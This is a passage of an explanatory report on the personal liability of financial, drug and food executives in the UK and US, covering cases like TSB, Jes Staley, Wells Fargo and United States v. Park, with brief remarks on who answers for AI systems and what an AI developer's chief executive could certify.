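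The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Banks usually fail after years of decisions by many people, and a prosecutor would have to trace the collapse to one of those decisions. The offence also doesn't apply if the bank survives, however reckless its managers were and however much its customers lost.

No prosecutor appears to have charged anyone with the offence since it took effect in March 2016. Prosecutors have had few opportunities. The best-known case of a failing bank is Silicon Valley Bank UK, which the Bank of England used its powers to sell to HSBC for £1 in March 2023, but Silicon Valley Bank UK collapsed after a run on its American parent.

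### The TSB migration

The case under this regime that comes closest to a technical safety failure is TSB's move to a new banking platform. TSB had been renting its platform from its former owner, Lloyds. Sabadell, the Spanish bank that bought TSB in 2015, had its own technology company, SABIS, build a replacement. TSB moved its customers' data to the new platform over a weekend in April 2018. Many customers then couldn't get into their accounts, and some could see other people's.

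Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* reports that the failure affected 5.2 million customers and that some waited more than six months for normal service. TSB paid customers £32.7m in redress, and in December 2022 the two regulators fined the bank £48.65m.

Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) found that he had broken the conduct rule that requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps to make their part of the business comply with regulation. The notice covers the period from 7 March 2016, the regime's first day, to 22 April 2018, the weekend of the migration.

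The Bank of England found that he did not make sure that TSB kept reassessing its supplier's ability to do the job, or that it got enough assurance that the supplier was ready to run the new platform. It also found that he then assured TSB's board that the supplier was ready, without considering carefully enough whether he needed to investigate further.

Abarca was responsible for supervising the supplier, SABIS, and he told the board, without enough basis, that it could rely on the company. The PRA therefore did not have to show that he had written bad software, or even that he could have found the faults himself. The regime did not apply to SABIS's own executives, who built the system, unless they also held a role at a UK financial firm.

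The PRA set Abarca's penalty at £116,600, then reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he agreed to settle. TSB's fine was about 600 times larger. The notice came five years after the migration. It's hard to believe that such a small penalty would change the mind of an executive under pressure to launch on time, although the damage to Abarca's career may well have hurt him more than the fine.

The PRA did not use the four-part duty of responsibility against Abarca. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* points out that the PRA's findings concerned Abarca's own conduct, so the case left open whether a senior manager would be liable for their subordinates' failings. No published penalty since then appears to rest on the duty. The law is still largely untested for a manager who knew too little because subordinates kept quiet.

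### Two cases against Jes Staley

In 2016 Barclays received anonymous letters criticising a senior employee it had recently hired, and its chief executive, Jes Staley, tried to have the bank's security staff identify the author of one of them. In 2018 the FCA and PRA together fined him £642,430 for failing to act with due skill and care, because he had a conflict of interest and should have kept out of the matter. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, but he kept his job.

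The second case ended Staley's career in UK banking. In 2019 the FCA asked Barclays about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. In a letter that Staley had approved, Barclays claimed that the two men did not have a close relationship and gave misleading information about when they were last in contact. But Staley had described Epstein in emails as one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025).

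In 2023 the FCA decided to ban him from senior roles in financial services and fine him £1.8m. He took the case to the Upper Tribunal, which upheld the ban in June 2025. The tribunal found that he knew the letter was inaccurate, had a clear motive for playing down the friendship, and had recklessly misled the regulator, according to *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025) by Fountain Court, the barristers' chambers that acted for the FCA.

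The tribunal reduced the fine to £1.1m. According to CMS's *Upper Tribunal Decision/FCA* (2025), it did so because Barclays had refused, after the FCA's decision, to release deferred shares that Staley might otherwise have received. A report on Lexis+, a legal information service, puts his total forgone pay at £17.8m, about 16 times the fine. A highly paid executive can therefore lose more from withheld pay and the jobs that a ban rules out than from the fine itself.

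Both cases concerned Staley's own actions rather than bad management of the bank. He interfered with a whistleblower's anonymity and approved a misleading letter, and both acts left a written record. This kind of misconduct is much easier to attribute to a chief executive than a failure several levels below.

### How often regulators act

On 27 April 2022, the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers and another 16 into other people covered by the regime. Macfarlanes took these figures from the FCA's answer to a freedom-of-information request and expected more fines within two years. An investigation can end without any action, so the figures don't show how many managers were punished.

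Regulators have had more success at small firms. Toni Fox and David Price were directors of CFP Management, which advised on 1,470 pension transfers worth more than £392m. According to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal ruling in the cases of Toni Fox*, they "designed, oversaw and personally operated" a flawed advice model. The tribunal upheld their bans and the loss of their senior-management approvals, and agreed they should pay substantial fines. The FCA had originally decided on £681,536 for Fox and £632,594 for Price, each several times Abarca's penalty.

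The FCA had to rely on older rules because all the advice in that case was given before the regime applied to such firms. It didn't need a responsibilities map to identify the people responsible, since two directors ran everything themselves. Parliament designed the map for large banks, where it was hard to attribute failures to individuals, but very few cases involving large banks have been completed so far.

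### Who answers for a bank's AI

UK regulators raised the idea of a senior manager for artificial intelligence in a 2022 discussion paper, but most of the firms that replied thought the existing structure was enough. The FCA's *AI Update* of 2024 kept that structure, so the senior manager who runs an activity is also responsible for the AI used in it. If a lending model discriminates against applicants, the FCA would look first at the manager responsible for lending, though the chief operations officer is responsible for the bank's technology more generally.

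This leaves open how much a manager must understand about a model the bank bought from another company. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. The Abarca case suggests that a manager could not rely on the supplier's word alone.

The regulators have been more specific about attacks that use AI. In November 2026 they proposed guidance on cyber risk that, according to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), would shape how supervisors judge whether senior managers took reasonable steps. Firms would have to measure themselves against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber-defence agency. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026)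 stresses that the proposals create no new rules. They would still matter in an enforcement case, because an operations chief who had ignored a published benchmark would struggle to show that they had taken reasonable steps.

### What the reforms change

The government and both regulators want to halve the administrative burden of the regime as part of a plan to make the financial sector grow. They made minor changes in April 2026, such as giving firms more time to apply for approval after an unexpected departure. The larger proposals came in October:

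| Part of the regime | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A regulator approves every senior manager before appointment | Approval remains for the top roles, including chief executive, chair, finance, risk and operations. For some others, such as head of internal audit, the firm does the checks and notifies the regulator |
| Statements and maps | The firm submits them and sends in revised versions | The firm keeps them up to date and supplies them on request |
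| Prescribed responsibilities | A longer list | A shorter list |
| Yearly certification | About 139,000 people | Abolished |
| Duty of responsibility | Applies to all senior managers | No change |

National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) reports that the regulators kept the approval requirement for operations chiefs because of the risks from AI and cyber incidents, and will reconsider it after two years. Katten puts the current annual cost of compliance at £434.5m and the expected reduction at about 53%, or roughly £230m a year. Ending certification would account for £133m of that.

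Most of these changes need legislation. The UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) page shows the bill had passed the House of Lords and was in the Commons in late November. If it becomes law, the new rules should take effect in the second half of 2027.

Those who want to end certification argue that it produces paperwork without changing behaviour. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 responses to a consultation. Several respondents called the certificate a formality, and large firms described thousands of repeated assessments every year. Most of the named respondents were financial firms and their trade associations, which pay for the process and have an interest in ending it. They may be right, but their responses are weak evidence that certification never prevented anything. A small minority said it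 supports a culture of accountability below the senior managers. Studies of how the regime affects behaviour, discussed in a later section, are better evidence.

Several firms also told the government that the accountability rules deter foreign candidates, particularly Americans. This gives some support to CMS's 2013 warning, though the firms also cited the UK's rules on deferring bonuses as an obstacle.

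Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' concern that ending prior approval for some roles might let firms appoint unsuitable people whom a regulator would have stopped. The regulators could still demand approval in exceptional cases, and a manager appointed by notification would have the same duties as any other.

The FCA's plan to abolish a catch-all role called "other overall responsibility" may matter more. Large firms give this role to executives who run an area that no other designated role covers. The remaining senior managers would take over those executives' responsibilities. To make this workable, the FCA would let firms rely more on delegation and layers of management to demonstrate accountability, according to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification* (2026). The Commission blamed extensive delegation for the failures of enforcement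 before 2013. With fewer senior managers, each responsible for more, any of them could more easily say that they had reasonably left a problem to someone else.

### Australia, Ireland and Hong Kong

Other financial centres have copied the idea of naming managers, but with different sanctions. Hong Kong's version is the lightest. Since 2017 its Securities and Futures Commission has required licensed firms to name a manager in charge of each of eight core functions, including information technology. The circular that introduced this requirement created no new liability, so the commission has to rely on the powers it already had over people who manage such firms.

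Ireland's regime is the most similar to the UK's. Its Individual Accountability Framework became law in 2023, and since July 2024 banks, insurers and some investment firms have had to give their senior executives statements of responsibilities. Those executives have a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their areas, and the Central Bank of Ireland can fine an individual up to €1m. The 2023 act also lets the Central Bank pursue managers directly for breaching their own duties. Previously, it had to prove a case against the firm before it could pursue a manager who had taken part in the breach.

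Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension funds since March 2025. If two executives share a responsibility, both are accountable for all of it, which makes it harder for either to blame the other. Parliament decided against civil fines for executives for a breach of accountability obligations alone. Instead, the regulators can disqualify them, and the firm must cut their bonuses. So that this is possible, the firm generally has to hold back at least 40% of an executive's variable pay for at least four years.

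## What does a US chief executive risk by signing the accounts?

US law relies on a signature and has no equivalent of the UK's responsibilities map. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and finance chief of every public company must personally certify its annual and quarterly reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a report they know is false can go to prison for up to 20 years, but prosecutors have to prove what the executive knew. Bank executives also answer to regulators who can fine them or ban them from banking. After the Wells Fargo fake-accounts scandal, the main US banking regulator pursued eleven executives. The eight who settled early paid $43m in total, while the three who kept contesting their cases paid $150,000.

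### What the executive signs

Congress passed the act after huge accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. It contains two separate certifications. Under section 302, as set out in the U.S. Code (2010), each signing officer certifies that:

1. They have reviewed the report.
2. Based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue or misleading statement about anything important.
3. Based on their knowledge, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition and results.
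4. They are responsible for the company's internal controls, have designed them so that important information reaches the officers who sign, and have evaluated them within the previous 90 days.
5. They have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in the controls, and about any fraud involving managers or staff with an important role in them.
6. The report states whether the controls have changed significantly since the evaluation.

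The words "based on their knowledge" protect an honest officer whose subordinates lied. They don't appear in the fourth item, where the officer takes responsibility for the system that is supposed to report bad news to senior executives. Poor internal communication can protect an executive under Delaware's oversight duty, but under section 302 the executive is responsible for it.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, enforces section 302 through civil cases. Section 906 creates a criminal offence and requires a shorter statement. The officer certifies that the report complies fully with the reporting requirements of securities law and, in words quoted by the Federalist Society's *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Statute*, that it "fairly presents, in all material respects," the company's financial condition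 and results. The maximum penalties, listed in FindLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1350*, depend on the officer's state of mind:

| Offence | Maximum fine | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Certifying a report while knowing that it falls short | $1m | 10 years |
| Wilfully certifying a report while knowing that it falls short | $5m | 20 years |

In criminal law, "wilfully" usually means that the person also knew they were breaking the law. Both versions of the offence require the prosecutor to prove that the officer knew the report was wrong. An officer who signs the report without reading it commits no crime under section 906, unless they were deliberately avoiding the truth.

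### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy founded and ran HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals that overstated its earnings by $2.7bn. He was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley, according to CNN/Money (2005). The case against him looked very strong. PBS's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges* reports that fifteen former executives had pleaded guilty and that five of them, all former finance chiefs, testified against him. One of the five, Weston Smith, had pleaded guilty to false certification.

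Scrushy blamed the fraud on his subordinates, including all five finance chiefs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Former HealthSouth chief executive acquitted on all counts in fraud case*. He did not testify. In June 2005, after 21 days of deliberation, the jury acquitted him on all counts.

The jury gave no reasons, so the verdict may reveal little about section 906. One lawyer interviewed for The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* thought prosecutors had brought too many charges and jurors had struggled with a 37-page verdict form. Another, Timothy Hoeffner, pointed out that if the jury had decided that Scrushy knew of the fraud, it would naturally have convicted him of false certification too. Similarly, litigators said that a certification charge against Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom, whom a jury had convicted of fraud that year, would probably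 have added just one more guilty count.

So section 906 seldom decides whether an executive is convicted. Prosecutors who can prove that a chief executive knew the accounts were false can usually win a fraud conviction anyway, and without that proof both charges will fail. The signature helps prosecutors somewhat by proving that the executive vouched for the figures, but it doesn't prove that the executive knew the figures were wrong.

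Scrushy did worse in civil court, where the standard of proof is lower. In 2009 an Alabama judge hearing a shareholders' lawsuit found that he had known about the fraud and ordered him to pay HealthSouth about $2.9bn.

Prosecutors have continued to use section 906, and one later indictment concerned a certification with an allegedly fake signature. *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) summarises a study of prosecutions after scandals in finance and at companies such as Boeing and BP. The study found that cases mostly failed because prosecutors could not win convictions or keep them on appeal. Harsher sentences would not solve that problem, and the law already allowed very long prison terms.

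### An easier case that the SEC rarely brings

The SEC does not have to prove that an executive knew a certification was false, because negligence is enough to breach its rule on section 302 certifications. A study by Marc Steinberg and A. B. Steinberg, summarised in *Unflexed Muscle* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), found that the SEC alleged a breach of the rule by a chief executive or finance chief in fewer than two dozen cases from 2020 to 2024. In fiscal years 2023 and 2024 alone, the SEC brought 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds.

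Most of the executives the SEC did pursue ran small companies. It had never brought a case based only on a negligent certification, and apparently had brought just one based only on a knowingly false one. In the rest, it added the certification charge to a fraud claim that already required proof of wrongful conduct. The Steinbergs call this a deliberate policy choice. If they're right, the main weakness is enforcement, which a better-drafted certificate wouldn't fix.

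### Relying on a subordinate's signature

No chief executive can personally check every figure in a large company's report, so many companies have the head of each division sign a sub-certification for the part about that division. If that part turns out to be false, investigators have a named person who was close enough to the facts to know. The chief executive can also argue in their defence that they relied on the subordinate's signature.

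The SEC rejected that defence in the case of John Stumpf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo. Under pressure to meet sales targets, the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. These accounts inflated the bank's "cross-sell metric", the average number of its products each household used. The bank presented the metric to investors as proof that its strategy was working.

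According to the SEC's *In the Matter of John G. Stumpf* (2020), Stumpf certified five misleading reports between August 2015 and August 2016. He relied on sub-certifications from Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail division, and others. By then he had good reason to doubt her:

- In spring 2015 the chair of the board's risk committee complained to him twice that Tolstedt's presentations played down the misconduct.
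- In June 2015 the bank's main regulator wrote to him that its oversight of sales practices was weak.
- In December 2015 two directors recommended replacing her.
- In January 2016 her own team showed him that the metric would fall from 6.13 to 5.17 if it included only products that customers actively used.

The next month, he certified an annual report that put the metric at 6.11.

The SEC concluded that it was unreasonable for him to rely on Tolstedt and other senior officers, and he paid $2.5m without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not have to prove that he knew the reports were misleading, because it relied on provisions of the Securities Act of 1933 that require only negligence. Although the case was about certifications, it did not charge him under the section 302 rule.

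On the same day, the SEC (2020) accused Tolstedt of fraud, partly for signing misleading sub-certifications. According to UPI (2020), her lawyer replied that her statements were true and "thoroughly vetted by others" under the bank's own procedures. The chief executive had relied on Tolstedt as head of the division, and she said she had relied on the bank's checks. Sub-certification lets investigators question more people, but each of them can blame somebody else.

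### Paying back a bonus

An executive who did nothing wrong can still lose pay if the accounts turn out to be wrong. Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley applies when misconduct causes a company to restate its accounts. The chief executive and finance chief must then repay any bonus, incentive pay or share-based pay they received in the 12 months after the company first published the faulty accounts. They must also repay any profit from selling the company's shares in that period.

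The section doesn't specify whose misconduct counts, and in *SEC v. Jensen* (2016) a federal appeals court held that the executives need not have taken part in it. The SEC had already used this reading against Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto. The SEC did not accuse him of taking part in the company's accounting fraud, but in 2011 he agreed to return $2.8m.

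Only the SEC can enforce section 304, and it has done so sparingly. In 2022 it adopted rule 10D-1, under which stock exchanges must require every listed company to recover excess incentive pay from all its executive officers after a restatement, whether or not anyone misbehaved. The rule covers the three previous financial years. It also forbids the company to indemnify the executive or to pay for insurance against the loss.

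Suppose a chief executive receives a $10m bonus based on reported profits and makes $5m from selling shares soon afterwards. The company then restates its accounts, and the bonus would have been $7m on the correct figures. Under rule 10D-1, the company must recover the $3m excess. If the error came from misconduct, even by other people at the company, the SEC can use section 304 to demand the full $15m.

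The ban on indemnification closes the gap that Admati and colleagues modelled. But the rule doesn't cover salaries, or shares that an executive receives only for staying in the job.

Both clawbacks depend on a restatement. Wells Fargo's fake accounts badly harmed its customers but did not force the bank to restate its financial statements, so section 304 did not apply. The board acted anyway, and Stumpf forfeited about $41m in shares he had not yet fully earned. The board later clawed back another $28m. The total was more than three times what he paid the SEC and the banking regulator.

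### Fines and bans for bank executives

The banking regulator was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. US banking agencies can fine an individual, order them to change their conduct, or ban them from working at any federally insured bank. To impose a ban, an agency has to establish three things:

- The person broke the law, followed an unsafe practice or breached a duty to the bank.
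- This harmed the bank or its depositors, or benefited the person.
- The person was dishonest, or showed wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety.

The agency brings the case before an administrative judge, and its own head makes the final decision. The executive can challenge that decision in a federal appeals court. The agency needs to show only that its allegations are more likely true than not. Federal rules prevent a bank or its insurer from paying the fine, though insurance can pay for the defence.

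The OCC (2020) charged five former Wells Fargo executives in January 2020 and announced settlements with Stumpf and two others on the same day. It settled with three more that September. The table shows how all eleven cases ended.

| Executive | What the OCC sought in 2020 | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf, chief executive | Settled at once | $17.5m and a ban |
| Carrie Tolstedt, head of retail banking | $25m and a ban | $17m and a ban |
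| James Strother, general counsel | $5m | $3.5m |
| Claudia Russ Anderson, retail division's risk officer | $5m and a ban | No fine and no ban |
| David Julian, chief auditor | $2m | $100,000 |
| Paul McLinko, audit director | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Five other executives | Settled without contested charges | $350,000 to $2.25m each, and one ban |

Stumpf's fine was far larger than the £81,620 that Carlos Abarca paid over the TSB migration. Stumpf and Tolstedt together paid four-fifths of the $43m that the OCC collected from the eight early settlements.

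The other three cases took more than five years. The administrative judge made his recommendations in December 2022, after a 38-day hearing, but the head of the OCC did not issue final decisions until January 2025. According to the OCC (2025), Russ Anderson had failed to challenge the bank's sales incentives and had given examiners false or incomplete information, and the two auditors had failed to detect or report the misconduct properly. The decisions raised the penalties to $10m for Russ Anderson, $7m for Julian and $1.5m for McLinko.

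All three appealed, and within a year the OCC settled for less than 1% of the $18.5m it had ordered them to pay. Russ Anderson can work at a bank again if she gives its president or chief executive a copy of her settlement order. According to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, corporate insurance paid for the defence of all three, which probably cost tens of millions of dollars and possibly more than $100m.

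The OCC has not explained why it gave up so much. It maintains that every case was justified, and that the bank had also clawed back millions of dollars of Russ Anderson's pay. Chris McNeil, the now-retired judge who heard the cases, suspected that the OCC expected to lose in the appeals courts. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court had ruled that the SEC must go before a jury to seek fines for securities fraud, and Russ Anderson raised similar objections to the OCC's process. But in September 2025 another appeals court held that *Jarkesy* did not apply to the OCC and upheld bans and $250,000 in fines for executives of a failed Texas bank, according to Orrick's *Fifth Circuit upholds OCC enforcement action* (2025). So the law was unsettled but not clearly against the OCC when it dropped its fine against Russ Anderson the next month. The OCC's change of leadership in July may also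 have mattered.

The long case was still a punishment of sorts. Russ Anderson told American Banker that she had feared bankruptcy and that the case had disrupted nine years of her life. But a long case would harm guilty and innocent executives alike, so it gives them less reason to behave well than a reliable penalty would.

Prosecutors charged only one executive, Tolstedt, with a crime. She admitted obstructing a bank examination by helping to prepare a 2015 memo that she knew the OCC would see. The memo left out how many staff had lost their jobs over sales misconduct, which was roughly 1,000 to 1,200 a year. Like Jes Staley in the UK, she got into the most serious trouble over a misleading document for a regulator.

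Prosecutors asked for a year in prison for Tolstedt. American Banker's *No prison for Tolstedt in Wells Fargo scandal* reports that the judge gave her three years of probation, including six months of home confinement, partly because the judge did not think one defendant should "bear the weight of this entire scandal". Tolstedt also lost about $65m in pay to Wells Fargo's clawbacks and paid more than $21m to the OCC and SEC.

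### What there is to certify against

A certificate is most useful before anything goes wrong. An officer who must sign needs a reason to believe each statement in the report, and FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* advises that they should be able to explain that reason. So they have to ask questions, and the company has to build a system for answering them. Once an officer has received a warning, they can't easily claim that the subject was someone else's job.

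These checks cost money. Cunningham (2025) told a congressional subcommittee that Congress should reassess section 404(b) of the act, which requires outside auditors to examine many companies' financial controls. A later section covers studies of whether the checks improve companies' behaviour.

The certificate also needs a standard. A finance chief who certifies a profit figure relies on accounting rules that the company did not write, and an auditor can apply the same rules and get much the same answer. No such rules governed Wells Fargo's cross-sell metric. In 2016 the bank changed its definition of a household, which raised its figure for February of that year from 6.09 to 6.28 even though no customer was using more products. The SEC could still challenge the metric, because the bank had told investors that it counted products customers "used". If the bank had described the metric more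 vaguely, the SEC's case would have been much harder.

An AI developer's chief executive who certified that a model was "safe" would be in a similar position, since no accepted rules define how safe a model must be or how to measure its safety. Certifying that the company had followed the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires would be more precise, but the company writes that framework and can loosen it.

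Proposals for AI safety certifications, which a later section covers, therefore depend heavily on what the officer has to sign. A certification modelled on the parts of section 302 about controls would need less agreement about what counts as safe than one modelled on the parts about accuracy. A chief executive could truthfully certify, or refuse to certify, that the company had run a specified test or that an alert like OpenAI's in June 2026 would reach someone with the power to stop the work.

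## When can a drug or food executive be convicted without having known of the violation?

A US jury can convict a food or drug executive if the company sold a contaminated or mislabelled product and the executive had the power to prevent it. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the executive knew. Cases like Richard Scrushy's are so hard because prosecutors do have to prove what the chief executive knew. Lawyers call the food and drug rule the responsible corporate officer doctrine, or the Park doctrine, after a supermarket chief whose conviction the Supreme Court upheld in 1975. In practice, prosecutors have mostly used it against executives they believed did know, and since 2025 federal policy has discouraged strict liability prosecutions.

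The European Union instead requires a named professional, the Qualified Person, to certify each batch of medicine before the company may sell it.

### The drug repackager in Buffalo

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 makes it a misdemeanour to ship "adulterated" or "misbranded" products across state lines, and conviction doesn't require intent. Broadly, an adulterated product is contaminated, substandard or kept in dirty conditions, and a misbranded one has a false or inadequate label.

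Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and repacked them under its own label. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the jury convicted him on three counts but could not reach a verdict on the company. An appeals court overturned his conviction because it thought only the company had broken the law.

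The Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people, and that if the law punished only the company, a fine would become a "license fee" for illegitimate business. Some hardship was unavoidable, he reasoned, and Congress had chosen to place it on people who at least had the opportunity to find out about the danger rather than on customers, who had none.

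Justice Frank Murphy replied for the dissenters that guilt is personal. Nobody had shown that Dotterweich knew of the shipments, let alone took part in them. Murphy accepted that Congress could make a manager criminally liable for other people's acts, but thought Congress had to say so plainly.

The majority refused to define which employees had a "responsible share" in a violation, and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. Dotterweich's own sentence was light. The trial court fined him $500 on each of three counts, suspended two of the fines, and gave him 60 days' probation, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's case-law database.

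### Rats in the Baltimore warehouse

John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days in the Baltimore warehouse and found rodent droppings and gnawed packaging. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. He asked his head of legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore vice president was already investigating and would fix the problem. When inspectors returned in March, the warehouse was cleaner but still held food that rodents had contaminated.

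The government charged both Acme and Park with five counts. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial and argued that he had delegated sanitation to "dependable subordinates". Under cross-examination he conceded that the same people, apart from the divisional vice president, were responsible for sanitation in both cities, and that his system "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 a count, or $250 in all.

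An appeals court ordered a new trial, but the Supreme Court reinstated the conviction by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger (1975), in *United States v. Park*, set out what the prosecution has to prove once it has shown that the company broke the law:

1. Because of their position in the company, the defendant had the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation, or to correct it promptly.
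2. The defendant failed to do so.

A job title is not enough to convict an executive. An executive can also argue that they were powerless to prevent or correct the violation, because the act does not require what is "objectively impossible". The defendant has to raise this defence and produce some evidence for it. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had that power. The defendant's burden is much lighter than the one the UK Parliament first wrote for senior bankers, who would have had to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. Burger doubted that this defence would have helped Park, because a chief executive could prevent elementary failures in 16 warehouses even if nobody could supervise daily conditions in 874 shops.

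The 1970 letter mattered because it warned Park that he couldn't rely on his system of delegation. So Park knew a good deal, even though liability without knowledge is named after his case.

### Does the executive have to be at fault?

Justice Potter Stewart, joined in dissent by two other justices, accepted that an executive could be guilty without being aware of wrongdoing. But he thought the jury had to find at least negligence, and that the majority had itself used "the language of negligence" in its reasoning. The trial judge had told jurors to decide whether Park had a "responsible relation to the situation" without explaining what that meant. Stewart thought this amounted to telling them to find Park guilty if they found him guilty.

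The majority wrote that the test implies "some measure of blameworthiness". But the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021) says the government can convict a responsible official without proving intent "or even negligence".

The two readings give different results for a careful executive whose company still breaks the law. Suppose a chief executive hires a reputable pest-control firm to inspect every warehouse each month, and the firm fakes its reports. She would not be guilty under a negligence standard, because she took reasonable care. But she wasn't powerless, since she could have ordered a second inspection, so a jury could convict her on the FDA's reading.

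According to Burger, the Senate voted in 1948 to limit the crime to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but negotiators from the House and Senate removed the limit.

### Penalties and referrals

Park faced at most a year in prison and a $1,000 fine on each count. The prison terms are unchanged, but the fines are now much larger. The table combines figures from two publications by the law firm Ropes & Gray, *DOJ Intensifies Pressure Against Corporate Executives in Off-Label Marketing Arena* (2007) and *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026).

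| Violation | Must the prosecutor prove intent? | Usual maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| First violation | No | 1 year and $100,000 |
| Violation after an earlier conviction | No | 3 years and $250,000 |
| Violation with intent to defraud or mislead | Yes | 3 years and $250,000 |

The middle row is the harshest part of the scheme because an executive with one earlier conviction can be convicted of a felony for a second violation they knew nothing about. This was one of Stewart's main worries.

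The FDA cannot prosecute anyone itself, so it refers cases to the Department of Justice. Its manual tells staff to consider the official's position, relationship to the violation and authority to stop it. They should also consider:

- whether the violation harmed the public or could have done so
- whether it was obvious, widespread or serious
- whether it was part of a pattern, or followed warnings that the company ignored
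- whether the evidence is good and the case is a sensible use of resources

Knowledge of the violation isn't required, but it can count in favour of a referral. Under the manual, none of these factors binds the agency. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Finally Releases “Non-binding” Park Doctrine Criteria* (2011) complained that they were therefore "not really criteria at all". They give executives little help in judging in advance whether they are safe.

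### The Purdue executives

Purdue Frederick's sales staff misled doctors about how addictive its opioid painkiller OxyContin was, and in 2007 the company pleaded guilty to felony misbranding. Three of its executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanour misbranding as responsible officers, without admitting that they had known about the false claims. Michael Friedman, the president, agreed to pay $19m; Howard Udell, the top lawyer, $8m; and Paul Goldenheim, the former medical chief, $7.5m. The judge gave each of them three years' probation and 400 hours of community service.

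They then faced a second penalty, exclusion from federal health programmes such as Medicare and Medicaid. These programmes won't pay for anything an excluded person helps to provide, so a company that sells medicines to their patients can hardly employ such a person. Mondaq's *Introduction* to the doctrine describes exclusion as career-ending. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) first excluded the three executives for 20 years and eventually reduced this to 12, although the normal period for this kind of conviction was three years.

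In *Friedman v. Sebelius* (2012), the executives argued that a misdemeanour requiring no dishonesty could not be one "relating to fraud", the ground for excluding them. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed, because the conduct underlying their convictions was the company's fraud. But it held that HHS had not properly explained why it excluded them for 12 years, and sent the case back.

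So an executive who pleads guilty without admitting personal dishonesty can still lose their career because of someone else's fraud. The FDA can also debar people, which bans them from working in any capacity for a company that has an approved drug or has applied for approval. It can debar someone for up to five years after certain misdemeanours, and must debar anyone convicted of certain felonies.

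### The DeCosters' eggs

Austin "Jack" DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 the company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that made an estimated 56,000 people ill. The company admitted shipping contaminated eggs and committing felonies that included bribing a federal inspector. It paid $6.8m.

The DeCosters each pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. The government agreed that it had found nobody at the company who knew at the time that the eggs it shipped were contaminated. The trial judge nevertheless sentenced each man to three months in jail and a $100,000 fine. They appealed, arguing that the Constitution does not allow prison for a crime that requires no guilty mind.

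The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the sentences in 2016 by two votes to one. Judge Diana Murphy held that the DeCosters were being jailed for their own failure to prevent the violation rather than for what their employees had done. She also thought three months was short enough to satisfy due process. The evidence of carelessness was strong, since tests had repeatedly found salmonella in the company's barns and hens, and Jack DeCoster had not adopted in Iowa the precautions that had worked at his farms in Maine.

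Judge Raymond Gruender agreed with the result, but only because he read *Park* as requiring negligence and thought the DeCosters had been negligent. Judge Arlen Beam dissented because he found no precedent for prison without some degree of guilty mind. The Supreme Court then declined to hear the case, which Liskow's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Decision Not to Take Certiorari* describes as a disappointment to the food and drug industries. Subject to Inquiry's *Executive Order on Overcriminalization* (2025) cites the Eighth Circuit's decision for the rule that an officer can be guilty without knowing of the violation. But the decision leaves some doubt about whether a court would jail an executive who had been careful.

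### When prosecutors can prove intent

Magellan Diagnostics sold devices that test blood for lead. Some malfunctioned and gave falsely low results, and prosecutors alleged that executives hid the fault. In March 2025 the former chief executive and the former operations chief pleaded guilty to felonies committed with intent to defraud and mislead. According to Ropes & Gray, the chief executive received a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine, and the operations chief nine months and $20,000.

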